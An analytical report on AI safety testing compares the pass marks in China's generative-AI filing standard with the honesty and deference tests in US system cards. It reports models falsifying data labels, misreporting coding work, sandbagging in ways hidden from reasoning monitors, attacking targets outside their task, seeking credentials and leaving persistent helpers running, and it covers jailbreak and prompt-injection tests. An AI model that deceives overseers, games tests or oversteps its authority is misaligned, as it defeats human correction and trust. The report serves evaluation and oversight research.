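A national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), succeeded it on 1 November 2025. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the new standard, which keeps the earlier marks for answers and refusals.

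| Test | Question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers | At least 2,000 questions covering 31 types of risk | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% acceptable in each check |
| Required refusals | At least 500 questions covering 17 of those types | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Wrongful refusals | At least 500 questions the model should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused |

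An answer is acceptable if it contains none of the 31 risks. The 90% pass mark applies to the model's raw output, before any filter. The easiest way to pass the other two tests would be to refuse every question, but a model that did so would fail the test for wrongful refusals. The questions in the refusal test must cover 13 subjects, including China's political system, history, "heroic martyrs", gender and health. Companies draw each sample at random from their own question banks, which they must update at least once a month.

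The company has to check its training data too. It may not use a source if more than 5% of the sampled content is illegal or "unhealthy". In a manual check of at least 4,000 items from the data, at least 96% must be clean.

The marks don't all have the same legal weight. TC260-003 had all three in its main text, but GB/T 45654 keeps only the 90% mark there and puts the two refusal marks in an appendix of reference methods. Although GB/T 45654 is formally a recommended standard, in practice a company that wants approval has little choice about following it. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment* describes the standards as "not merely advisory" and lists the 90% and 5% marks among the conditions for public release.

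### A worked example

Suppose a company's reviewers check 1,000 of a model's answers and accept 915, and the model refuses 287 of 300 questions it should refuse and 12 of 300 it should answer. The service passes if at least 90% of answers also pass the software check.

A different random sample would have given a slightly different score. The usual approximate 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed share and n is the number of questions. For the first test, that is 1.96 × √(0.915 × 0.085/1,000), or about 1.7 percentage points.

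| Test | Score | Pass mark | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers | 91.5% | At least 90% | Pass | 89.8% to 93.2% |
| Required refusals | 95.7% | At least 95% | Pass | 93.4% to 98.0% |
| Wrongful refusals | 4.0% | At most 5% | Pass | 1.8% to 6.2% |

All three intervals include failing values, but the standard requires only that the score itself meet the mark. A model whose true rate of acceptable answers is 89% would pass a single 1,000-question check about one time in six, and a model at 91% would fail about one time in eight. The company would need 918 acceptable answers to put the whole interval above 90%.

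These figures apply if the questions are a sample from a very large supply of similar ones. If the bank holds exactly 2,000 questions and only those matter, the reviewers have checked half of them, and the interval narrows to between 90.3% and 92.7%.

The formula leaves out the uncertainty in reviewers' judgments. Cui, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations*, had three legal experts label 249 answers. The experts' agreement was 0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the example, the pass would become a failure if a stricter reviewer rejected 16 more answers.

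The 90% pass mark is also an average over all 31 risks, with no minimum for any one of them. A company can meet the standard if only 20 of its 2,000 test questions cover answers that endanger someone's physical or mental health. A sample of 1,000 questions would include about 10 of these, so a model could fail all of them and lose only one percentage point.

### What the 31 risks cover

The standard does not sort its risks by honesty, deference and misuse resistance, and many of them fit none of the three.

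| Risks in the standard | Types | Minimum questions | Closest property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subversion, harm to national security or image, separatism and instability | 3 | 150 | None. This is political content control |
| Terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and obscenity | 3 | 150 | Misuse resistance |
| False and harmful information | 1 | 50 | Honesty, in part |
| Other content that the law prohibits | 1 | 50 | Depends on the law |
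| Discrimination | 9 | 450 | None |
| Commercial violations and harm to other people's rights | 12 | 240 | Misuse resistance, in part |
| Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services | 2 | 40 | Honesty, in part |
| Ignoring instructions, correction or shutdown | 0 | 0 | Deference |

The minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so the company decides how to distribute the other 870. It could use them to make most of the bank political, but the rules don't require that.

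Under China's filing rules, misuse resistance mostly means not producing forbidden content. The rules list no risk specifically about hacking or biological and chemical weapons, which take up much of an American system card. TC260-003 did tell companies to watch for models that could write malware, help create such weapons, deceive humans or copy themselves, but it set no test for these abilities, and the 2025 standard drops the passage.

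### Harmful requests and political ones

According to CEIAS, an acceptable response is either a refusal or an answer "within state-approved boundaries". A chatbot can therefore earn the same credit for refusing to discuss criticism of the Communist Party as for refusing to help someone defame a neighbour. As a result, readers can't tell from the overall score how well the model resists people who want to do harm.

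Cui and colleagues put 2,303 questions to 20 models and scored each category separately. Most of the questions came from a public set that Fudan University and the China Electronics Standardization Institute built. Chinese models scored higher in every category, with the widest gap on the Chinese constitution and "socialist core values" and a narrower one on commercial violations. But Claude 4.5 produced compliant answers 98.3% of the time and GPT-5.1 95.7%, compared with 96.8% for Moonshot's Kimi K2. American developers did not build their models to pass a Chinese filing, so much of the test probably measures restraint that developers elsewhere also want.

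On political questions, a model could pass the Chinese test by repeating an official falsehood, so a good score may even be evidence against honesty. *China's AI chatbots censor politically sensitive questions, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026) describes a study in *PNAS Nexus* which found that Chinese models were more likely than others to refuse politically charged questions or answer them inaccurately.

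### Accuracy and human control

The standard requires companies to use technical measures that reduce errors and bring answers closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". An assessor reads the technical documents to confirm that such measures exist, but there is no maximum error rate. The main question bank must include at least 20 questions on gross inaccuracy, a risk the standard associates with services such as medical or financial information, but the results count only toward the overall 90% pass mark. For general accuracy, the filing therefore needs only an aspirational claim, without a test of whether the model admits uncertainty or misleads its users.

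The rules on human control concern staff and procedures. A company must employ enough people to monitor the service, and assessors interview them to check whether they understand their duties. The company must also have emergency measures for the model. The standard has no test of whether the model stops when told to or stays within its instructions. This gap matters more now that models act as agents as well as chatbots. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the Chinese regime covers a system's data, model and output but not agents.

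### What a fixed mark gains and loses

A fixed pass mark makes failure hard to contest. A Chinese company whose model fails with a score of 88% can't have the kind of dispute that OpenAI had over GPT-5.3-Codex, and it can't lower the mark after seeing the result.

The scores are less comparable than they appear under a shared pass mark because each company writes its own questions. A score of 95% on an easy question bank may mean less than 91% on a hard one. Running every model on the public set, as Cui and colleagues did, gives a fairer comparison, and outsiders can do this for any model they can access.

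Companies also know what kinds of question to expect. The standard suggests that they use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retest it, and it does not bar them from training on the assessment questions. A high score could therefore partly reflect training on those questions or similar ones. The officials' own test is the main protection against this, but the Guangzhou guide does not describe the questions they use.

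The standard does not require companies to run the three tests with prompts designed to overcome refusals. Cui and colleagues tried two such prompts. The first gave the models a dangerous persona, and average compliance fell from 92.8% to 87.1%. The second also forbade refusal, and average compliance fell to 76.0%. With the second prompt, the Chinese models' average fell from 97.0% to 90.6%, barely above the pass mark, so some of them may have dropped below it. The other models' average fell from 88.6% to 61.4%.

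*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) interprets the numerical thresholds as a sign that regulators are willing to impose "capability-based AI safety standards". That reading is generous, because the pass marks are based on counts of bad answers, and none of the tests measures how much a model could help with a cyberattack or a weapon. The thresholds do show that a regulator can set a numerical pass mark for a safety test and apply it to more than a thousand services.

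### Changes in 2026

Most of this year's changes concern which products must file and how officials police them. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) reports that rules for AI companions and other services that imitate people took effect in July. That month, it also reports, the CAC announced that officials had dealt with more than 14,000 rule-breaking AI products in the first phase of a campaign. The same issue lists seven filings for AI that runs on the phone itself. The CAC added three more in September and October, along with one humanlike service. The 2025 standard requires models on phones to have a built-in module that screens answers by keyword and keeps safety logs, because the company can't filter everything from its own servers.

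China still had no comprehensive AI law by October, although its economic planning agency had said in July that it would speed up work on one. *Boiling the Frog* (2026) reports that China's standards body is preparing a mandatory national standard on the security of AI agents, which may come before the law. Unlike GB/T 45654, the standard would bind companies directly, and it could contain China's first required tests of deference.

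## What system cards test about honesty

China's filing rules don't include a separate score for honesty. American developers do test honesty in their system cards, but they use the word for several different things. A model may know many facts and still answer confidently when it doesn't know, or it may answer every question correctly and then misreport how it found the answers.

### Five things to measure

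The simplest honesty tests measure factual accuracy by asking a model questions with known answers and counting the wrong answers. SimpleQA Verified uses short questions that a model answers from memory, and Google DeepMind (2025) reported that accuracy on it rose from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on harder material, using ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. It measured how often Astra made any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. In both tests, a wrong answer counts as a failure whether the model had learned something false or was bluffing.

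To find out whether a model admits ignorance, testers have to record "I don't know" as a separate outcome and count a wrong answer as a failure. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tests for factual hallucinations and for "input hallucinations", in which a model invents material missing from the prompt, such as the contents of a file the user forgot to attach. Anthropic also tests whether the model goes along with a false premise.

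Researchers use the term sycophancy for telling users what they want to hear. A tester can ask a question, wait for the right answer and then object without giving a reason. The model fails if it backs down. A tester can also submit the same essay twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and compare the praise.

Deception is harder to establish, because a false statement is only a lie if the model had the information to know better. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) defines deception as "knowingly making false statements intended to be received as true". xAI measures this with a modified version of MASK, the benchmark it used for its earlier 50% limit on lying. In MASK, testers use neutral questions to find out what the model takes to be true, then ask again in a setting that rewards a different answer, such as drafting a company's press statement, and count a contradiction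 as a lie. For agents, testers can compare a model's report with its actions. In OpenAI's coding test, the model fails if its final message misrepresents the work, for example by claiming to have verified something it never checked.

The last property concerns the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. This text can leave out what determined the answer. OpenAI tests for this by changing something in a task, such as adding a hint, and having a second model, the monitor, judge whether the change affected the answer. In the strictest version, the monitor gets only the task and the reasoning. The score multiplies two rates, so if the monitor flags 80% of the answers that the hint influenced and clears 90% of those it didn't, the score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A low score means the reasoning obscured or omitted what influenced the answer.

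### The claims and their grades

The table gives the main honesty claims for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, plus one that Google published outside its cards. The Anthropic figure is from the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5, as reported in Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 is an earlier model than Opus 5.5.

| Claim | Test | Number | Who ran it | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
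| Astra makes fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol | Conversations in which users had flagged errors | "Substantially fewer" | OpenAI | Verifiable, without a pass mark |
| Astra misreports its coding work less often | Tasks chosen to elicit false reports | A quarter of Sol's rate | OpenAI | Verifiable, without a pass mark |
| Astra more often admits that its search tool is missing | Tasks that need a web search | A tenth of Sol's failure rate | OpenAI | Verifiable, without a pass mark |
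| Astra falsifies data less often | Labelling data in a simulated research project | 0.17% of runs, against 36% for Sol | Apollo Research | Verifiable, without a pass mark |
| Astra's reasoning reveals less than Sol's | A monitor reads the reasoning | Lower score at most lengths | OpenAI | Verifiable, without a pass mark |
| Fable 5 seldom gives a dishonest summary of its code | Summaries of coding work | 4.6% dishonest | Anthropic | Verifiable; no pass mark quoted |
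| Gemini 3 Pro is more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro | SimpleQA Verified | 72.1% correct, up from 54.5% | Google | Verifiable, without a pass mark |

Only the Google result comes from a public question set that anyone with access to the model could rerun. Its row is also one of the few with an absolute figure for both models.

In Apollo's tests, Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol in 36 of 100. With so few runs, Sol's true rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 46%, but even 27% is far above Astra's 0.17%. Apollo also ran 20,000 trials in which the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, and Astra produced no false labels. About 34 would have been expected at the baseline rate, so the explanation seems to have made a difference. That is reassuring, though it is slightly worrying that Astra sometimes falsified labels without the explanation. In some follow-up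 conversations, Astra repeated its false claims to a human or withheld a correction. Apollo had three days for all its tests and did not regard the low rates as substantial evidence either way, partly because Astra so often recognised that it was being tested.

In one set of health questions, the added material shifted Astra's answers, but in its reasoning Astra gave what looked like an independent justification. Its final answers acknowledged the added material more often than Sol's did. Astra would therefore seem more candid than Sol to a user who reads only the answers, but less candid to a supervisor who reads only the reasoning. On coding tasks that no honest solution could pass, Astra tended to describe a workaround as ordinary tidying of the code, while Sol was more likely to write plainly that it was bypassing the rule. OpenAI does not treat Astra's softer wording as proof of deliberate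 concealment.

Astra is also much better than Sol or the older GPT-5.5 Thinking at following instructions about the form or content of its reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When OpenAI tested this on reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words), Astra complied 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. In one trial, OpenAI asked for the identity of an official known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told the model to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk, then gave the right answer, which shows that a correct answer can follow an unrelated chain of thought. These tests measure an ability and do not show that Astra disguises its reasoning unprompted.

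The table has no row for Gemini 4 Argon. The alignment assessment in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) begins on page 90 and covers cheating, overreach and "specification gaming", which means satisfying the letter of a task while defeating its purpose. A model that cheats and then reports success is also dishonest, so this assessment bears on deception. No heading in the earlier pages mentions factual accuracy, admitting ignorance or flattery. The report has a long chapter on harmful manipulation, but Google places it under misuse, alongside weapons and hacking. Maier singled out one frank safety passage in the launch post for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and it is about exploits, not honesty.

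### Better than the last model

Most of these claims compare a model with an older one from the same company. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says hallucination and sycophancy are "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, except for "wet blanket" responses, which suggests that a model can overcorrect for flattery. The improvement may be large, but the summary doesn't say how much flattery remains.

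Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card reports safety scores as changes from an earlier model, and readers have to consult the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for the testing method. If every card did this, readers would have to go back through the whole series to find a starting value. The FDA's chains of predicate devices have the same weakness.

The choice of older model also matters. Digital Applied compares Fable 5's 4.6% with Sonnet 4.6's 65.2%. But Sonnet is a less capable class of model, and Anthropic writes that even Sonnet 5 falls short of recent Opus and Mythos models on alignment. A comparison with one of those would probably have shown a smaller difference.

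OpenAI's factual test has a subtler bias because it uses conversations in which earlier models made a mistake. A new model would probably do better on them even if it were no more accurate overall, because it makes different mistakes. OpenAI gives this explanation for a similar pattern in its jailbreak tests, where older models score badly on prompts designed to defeat them, but doesn't apply it to its factual results. Outsiders can't measure the effect because the conversations are private.

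It also helps to know whether a developer trained the model on anything like the test. xAI describes penalising dishonesty in training environments built to provoke it. OpenAI says it built its Auto-review and warnings tests after Astra's training had ended, but does not say this when describing the coding and search-tool tests. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that a model faking good behaviour could pass many of OpenAI's tests.

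### How a more accurate model can have a worse hallucination rate

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, publishes a "hallucination rate" based on its AA-Omniscience test, which consists of factual questions that a model may decline to answer. The rate is the share of questions *not answered correctly* on which the model guessed instead of declining. Because it leaves out correct answers, the rate can make a model seem less honest than another that gives more wrong answers. Suppose two models each face 1,000 questions. The first answers 900 correctly and guesses wrong on the other 100, so its rate is 100%. The second answers 200 correctly, guesses wrong on 400 and declines 400, so its rate is 50%, even though it gave four times as many wrong answers.

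| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 800 | 500 |
| Wrong answers | 120 | 150 |
| "I don't know" | 80 | 350 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 50% |
| Hallucination rate | 120 ÷ 200 = 60% | 150 ÷ 500 = 30% |
| Share of its answers that are wrong | 120 ÷ 920 = 13% | 150 ÷ 650 = 23% |

Model A has twice the hallucination rate of Model B, but it makes fewer false statements, and any answer it gives is more likely to be right. Model B's advantage is that it usually declines to answer when it doesn't have the right answer. Someone who can check the answers might prefer A, while someone who relies on the model to signal when to look elsewhere has a reason to prefer B. A low hallucination rate doesn't by itself make a model useful, since a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero.

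Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on Artificial Analysis's overall index in October, but it had a higher hallucination rate than its predecessor, Argon, according to *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026). The rates below come from two posts that Artificial Analysis published in 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* and, for GPT-6.2 Astra, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*. The last column gives the closest result the developer has reported, often for a different model.

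| Model | Hallucination rate | What the developer reports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% | GPT-6 Astra makes fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on flagged conversations |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% | 4.6% of Fable 5's code summaries were dishonest |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% | No entry in Google's card index as of 5 November |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | Gemini 3 Pro answered 72.1% of SimpleQA Verified correctly |

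The index is Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page, which listed Argon but not Carbon a week after Carbon's release to selected users.

The two columns are consistent, because a model can describe its own code accurately and still guess at the date of an obscure battle. GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% hallucination rate is a share of the questions it doesn't answer correctly, not of all questions. If it answered 60% of the questions correctly, it would give false answers to 59% of the remaining 40%, or about 24% of the total. If it answered only 40% correctly, the figure would be about 35%. Readers need both the accuracy score and the hallucination rate to work out how often the model gives false answers, and neither measures flattery, deception or reasoning.

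### The error rate that Texas challenged

A company that advertises a very low error rate takes a legal risk, as Pieces Technologies found in 2024. The Dallas company sold hospitals software that summarised patients' conditions and treatment for doctors and nurses. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, or fewer than one per 100,000. Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton investigated under the state's consumer protection law and alleged that the figures were likely inaccurate and may have misled hospitals about the product's safety.

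Such a claim would be very hard to prove. To be 95% confident that a severe error occurs less than once in 100,000 summaries, a company would have to check about 300,000 of them and find none. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours. Another difficulty is that the rate depends on who decides which errors are "severe". A wrong but harmless detail would not count.

The two sides settled in September 2024. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine. For five years, Pieces must explain what any advertised measure of its software's output means and how it calculated the result, or hire an independent auditor to substantiate the performance. It must also tell customers about known or reasonably knowable harmful uses of its products. Pieces objected to the way Paxton announced the settlement, saying that the agreement contained no challenge to the safety of its products. Paxton gave no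 competing error rate in his announcement, so the public never learned how often the software was wrong.

The settlement's terms would improve most system cards. A developer that had to define each measure and explain its calculation could not claim "substantially fewer errors" without giving its method. But the settlement binds only Pieces, which can avoid those duties by not advertising any numbers.

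In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Workado, which sold a detector of AI-written text, of advertising 98% accuracy when independent testing had found 53% on general text. The resulting order bars Workado from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence. In June 2025 Texas passed a general AI law, in force since January 2026, that lets the Attorney General demand the metrics a company uses to evaluate a system and the system's known limitations. California's SB 53 would help little in a case like Workado's because its ban on false statements doesn't cover claims about everyday accuracy.

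### Honesty properties missing from the cards

Neither the chapter on hallucinations nor the section on deceiving users in the Astra card contains a test of flattery. OpenAI has good reason to run one, because in April 2025 it withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT fawn over its users. It admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its pre-release evaluations had not been tracking the problem. One of the reasoning tests in the Astra card, "Patient Opinion", comes close. The test adds material, presumably a patient's view of their own case, that shifts the model's answers. But OpenAI scores how well the monitor detects the influence and does not report how often the answer got worse.

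The hallucination chapter also omits how often Astra declined to answer. Without that number, a reader can't tell whether Astra makes fewer errors because it answers more questions correctly or because it declines more often. The chapter also doesn't test calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right nine times in ten. Anthropic included calibration in its definition of honesty for Mythos Preview.

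OpenAI also gives no error rate for ordinary use. It chose hard cases and warns that errors should be much rarer in everyday conversations. The closest figure it gives is for coding. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks from its own staff, and its monitor attached a low-severity flag to 13.62% of Astra's attempts, down from 19.46% for Sol. OpenAI's examples of low-severity behaviour are overstating confidence and overclaiming success, but it doesn't say what share of the flags they account for. The monitor also judged the models by their reasoning, so part of the improvement may come from Astra writing down less of its reasoning.

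## What system cards test about deference to human control

OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks to check for exaggerated reports of success and for actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged 34 cases of such actions by GPT-6 Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks.

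These cases are failures of deference. A deferential system obeys the right party when instructions conflict, stays within the authorised task, accepts correction and shutdown, and leaves intact the means people use to supervise it. Developers publish many numbers on whether systems stay within the authorised task, but very few on shutdown.

### Conflicting instructions

An AI agent may receive instructions from its developer, from the business that built a product on it, from the user, and from any web page or email it reads. Developers rank these parties, usually in that order, and give text from a web page no authority. To test whether a model follows this ranking, they write cases in which a lower-ranked party contradicts a higher-ranked one. For example, a user might ask a shop's assistant for a discount code that the shop told it to keep secret. The score is the share of cases in which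 the model follows the higher-ranked party.

Astra resisted 99.99% of users' attempts to override higher instructions and 99.79% of attacks hidden in outside content, up from 96.23%. OpenAI calls the first test saturated, meaning that scores are now too close to the maximum to distinguish good models from better ones. The attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses in training, so Astra's training had included similar attacks.

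Gray Swan's outside attacks were probably harder to resist than the internal tests. They succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of cases within 15 attempts, while 15 independent attempts at the internal failure rate of 0.21% would succeed about 3% of the time.

Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5 performed about as well as or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in its system card, but also warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

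Each of these cases has a known right answer, so the tests can't show what an agent does when nobody has said what is allowed. OpenAI traces much of the misbehaviour in its coding traffic to such situations. Its models tend to assume that an action is permitted unless someone has clearly ruled it out.

### Staying within the task

Developers usually test deference to human control with simulated work. OpenAI built mock offices with email, a browser and sales software, then gave each model ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. Every task could be completed safely. Astra caused an unwanted outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, in 3.4% of the tasks, compared with 18.8% for Sol.

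OpenAI also ran the tasks with its confirmation policy, a written rule on when an agent must pause and ask the user. On its own, the policy would be an aspirational claim about intended behaviour, but OpenAI tested the models with and without it, which shows its effect. The policy cut Sol's rate to 8.0% but Astra's only to 3.0%. Astra made fewer unauthorised transactions (4.3%, down from 6.8%), but its rate of data leaks hardly changed.

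OpenAI also tested whether models would take a forbidden shortcut. It gave them very hard hacking exercises and planted an easier target nearby, outside the assigned task. At maximum effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of cases, and Astra never did.

OpenAI's card also includes a similar test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had a worse result. In AISI's simulated exercises, internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the rules didn't mention the internet, Astra took malicious action against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the rules excluded it more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500. Astra seems to respect a stated boundary much better than one it has to infer. The gap between 0% in OpenAI's exercise and 12% in AISI's also shows that a clean result on one test is weak evidence of how a model will behave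 on a similar one.

AISI could not tell how much Astra's behaviour depended on suspecting that the targets were fake. If Astra behaved badly because it suspected this, the result is weaker evidence of what it would do to a real target. Researchers usually have the opposite worry, that a model behaves well because it recognises a test.

### Replaying and reviewing real work

OpenAI's replay avoids some of this artificiality. The company keeps the history of a real conversation, has the new model write the last turn, and uses another model to simulate the tools. A judge asked to pick the real version from a pair chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

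The serious flags included using a service's credential without permission, weakening a safeguard on software releases, and giving an automated helper more access than its job needed. OpenAI also found that Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol, though it had fewer flags overall. The method covers only the last turn of each conversation, so it can't show how Astra would have handled the task from the start.

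Developers can also search records of what their models have already done, but it is hard to know where to look, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests for cases in which Claude had reached real outside systems, and found three. The search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, which dated from January 2026 and was found only in August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for review, and the company found nothing else as serious.

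These records came largely from tests and training, not from customers. The second search is much better evidence than the first, but it depends on the filter detecting signs of internet access and on a Claude model correctly judging other Claude models.

### Correction and shutdown

OpenAI's Auto-review test measures how a model responds to correction after a second model has blocked a command. On 22 September the company published results from a slightly updated version. Sol's failure rate was 7.3%, up from 5% in the original, and Astra still had no failures. If OpenAI had set a maximum failure rate of 6%, Sol would have passed the original test and failed the updated one. A useful pass mark therefore has to specify the version of the test as well as the number.

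A blocked command is a mild form of correction, because the agent can carry on with the rest of its work. Shutdown ends the work. To test it, a developer could give an agent a long task, tell it to stop halfway through, and count what it does next. The developer could vary who gives the order and how close the agent is to finishing. The alignment chapter of the Astra card has no such test. (The FDA's summary for IDx-DR has a comparable hole, since the study never tested whether doctors would question the software's answer.)

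OpenAI does describe a control outside the model: an internal monitoring system that can page staff, who can stop a workload whether or not the model would have complied. For a model on the company's own servers, this control may matter more than the model's willingness to be stopped. It is less reassuring for agents that set up other processes. In one flagged case, Astra scheduled an hourly helper with broad permissions, and a helper like that could keep running after someone stopped the original session.

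Anthropic relies heavily on automated audits. In a typical audit, one model plays the user and imitates the tools. It steers the model under test towards situations where that model might resist or overreach, and another model scores the transcript. This lets a developer test far more situations than human testers could, but the scores depend on the judging model, and the invented situations may look artificial. The card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 has a chapter on such an audit and a separate "goal-guarding evaluation", according to the contents of Mowshowitz's review. Goal-guarding means acting to stop further training from changing one's goals, so this evaluation is more directly relevant to correction than most.

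Anthropic also publishes a constitution, a written account of how Claude should behave, which asks the model to act consistently whether or not it thinks someone is testing it. Checking this would require measuring how much the model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test. As cheema points out, the card reports how often such suspicion shaped a choice but gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect, so readers have the constitution's request in place of that measurement.

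### The claims and their grades

| Claim | Test | Number | Who ran it | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra obeys higher-ranked instructions | Users try to override them | 99.99% resisted | OpenAI | Verifiable, without a pass mark |
| Opus 5.5 resists prompt injection at least about as well as Opus 5 | Several prompt-injection tests | No figure in the summary | Anthropic | Verifiable; no pass mark in the summary |
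| Astra causes fewer unwanted outcomes at work | Simulated offices, with the confirmation policy | 3.0%, against 8.0% for Sol | OpenAI | Verifiable, without a pass mark |
| Astra leaves forbidden targets alone | Hard hacking exercises with a planted shortcut | 0%, against 55.4% for Sol | OpenAI | Verifiable, without a pass mark |
| Astra sometimes attacks targets outside its task | Simulated hacking exercises | 60 of 499 runs; 2 of 500 with clearer rules | UK AISI | Verifiable, without a pass mark |
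| Astra seriously oversteps less often | Replayed staff coding tasks | 34 flags, against 73 for Sol | OpenAI | Verifiable, without a pass mark |
| Astra is harder than Sol to monitor | A second model reads both reasoning and actions | Lower scores than Sol at most lengths | OpenAI | Verifiable, without a pass mark |
| Claude should act the same whether or not it suspects a test | No measure of the change in behaviour | None | No tester | Aspirational (written specification) |
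| OpenAI will not let monitoring decline beyond a limit | None | Limit not stated | No tester | Aspirational |
| Astra stops when told to | None in the alignment chapter | None | No tester | Absent from that chapter |

The table has no rows for Google or Moonshot. Google's alignment assessment for Gemini 4 Argon mentions overreach in its headings, but the headings give no result to grade. Moonshot's one frank safety passage is about exploits rather than deference to human control.

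Deference also means something different for a model that anyone can download. Moonshot can't switch off a copy on someone else's computer or make its owner install a correction. Whoever runs the copy can stop it or retrain it to ignore everyone else. A good deference score for the original weights would be weak evidence of how retrained copies behave.

### A weakness without a limit

In the opening summary of the Astra card, OpenAI reports one of its least flattering findings, that the model's monitorability "has decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol". Monitorability is how well a supervisor, usually another model, can work out from the record what a model did and why.

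The decline depends on what the monitor can see. OpenAI tested monitors that read only the model's reasoning, only its actions, or the full record, which is what OpenAI's live system reads. In ordinary conditions, Astra was harder than Sol to monitor from reasoning alone or from the full record, but easier to monitor from actions alone.

OpenAI then instructed the models to misbehave without being caught. When they simulated sabotage of OpenAI's codebase, a specialised monitor with the full record caught nearly every attempt, but the live system sometimes failed to rate an attempt as urgent enough to page the security team. Monitoring did worst when OpenAI told Astra to deliberately fail a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading the reasoning caught under 11% of Astra's deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI writes that if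 Astra tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

That finding also matters outside deference, because developers use capability tests to decide which safeguards a model needs. A model that could deliberately fail those tests without being caught could end up with too few safeguards. OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from trials in which it ordered the model to evade monitoring. It says it released Astra because it found less misconduct overall in Astra than in Sol.

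This defence is reasonable but partly circular, because the monitor in the replayed coding tasks relied on the same reasoning that had become less informative. The planted-target and Auto-review tests don't have this problem because OpenAI scored them on the model's actions.

AISI's findings support the concern. AISI estimated that Astra, without writing out any reasoning, has a 50% chance of solving a mathematics problem that takes people 30.9 minutes. The equivalent figure for Sol was 3.6 minutes. AISI cautioned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, and it did not test whether Astra actually evades monitors.

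OpenAI promises that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. The monitorability chapter does not specify the limit or what would count as a new way of showing this. It also doesn't specify which monitor the limit applies to, although the monitors' scores moved in opposite directions. A checkable version of the promise, with invented figures, might read: "The full-record monitor must catch at least 95% of sabotage attempts in this test, with false alarms in no more than 1% of honest runs." OpenAI says it will share more about its approach in the coming months. Until it does, the next card could report another decline and still be consistent with the promise.

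### A release that a test stopped

GPT-6 Astra went on sale on 3 September despite this decline. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had meant to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

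OpenAI gave up a launch over its deference tests, which is the best evidence that these tests can change its decisions.

The alignment chapter of the GPT-6 Astra card, which OpenAI had published less than four weeks earlier, doesn't include the standard that was not met. It reports Astra's scores but gives no score that a later model must reach. The card also describes "blocking" evaluations, but these govern only internal use, and the description includes no threshold. The standard may have been a detailed set of pass marks, or little more than a requirement to do no worse than GPT-6 Astra, in which case it would change with every release.

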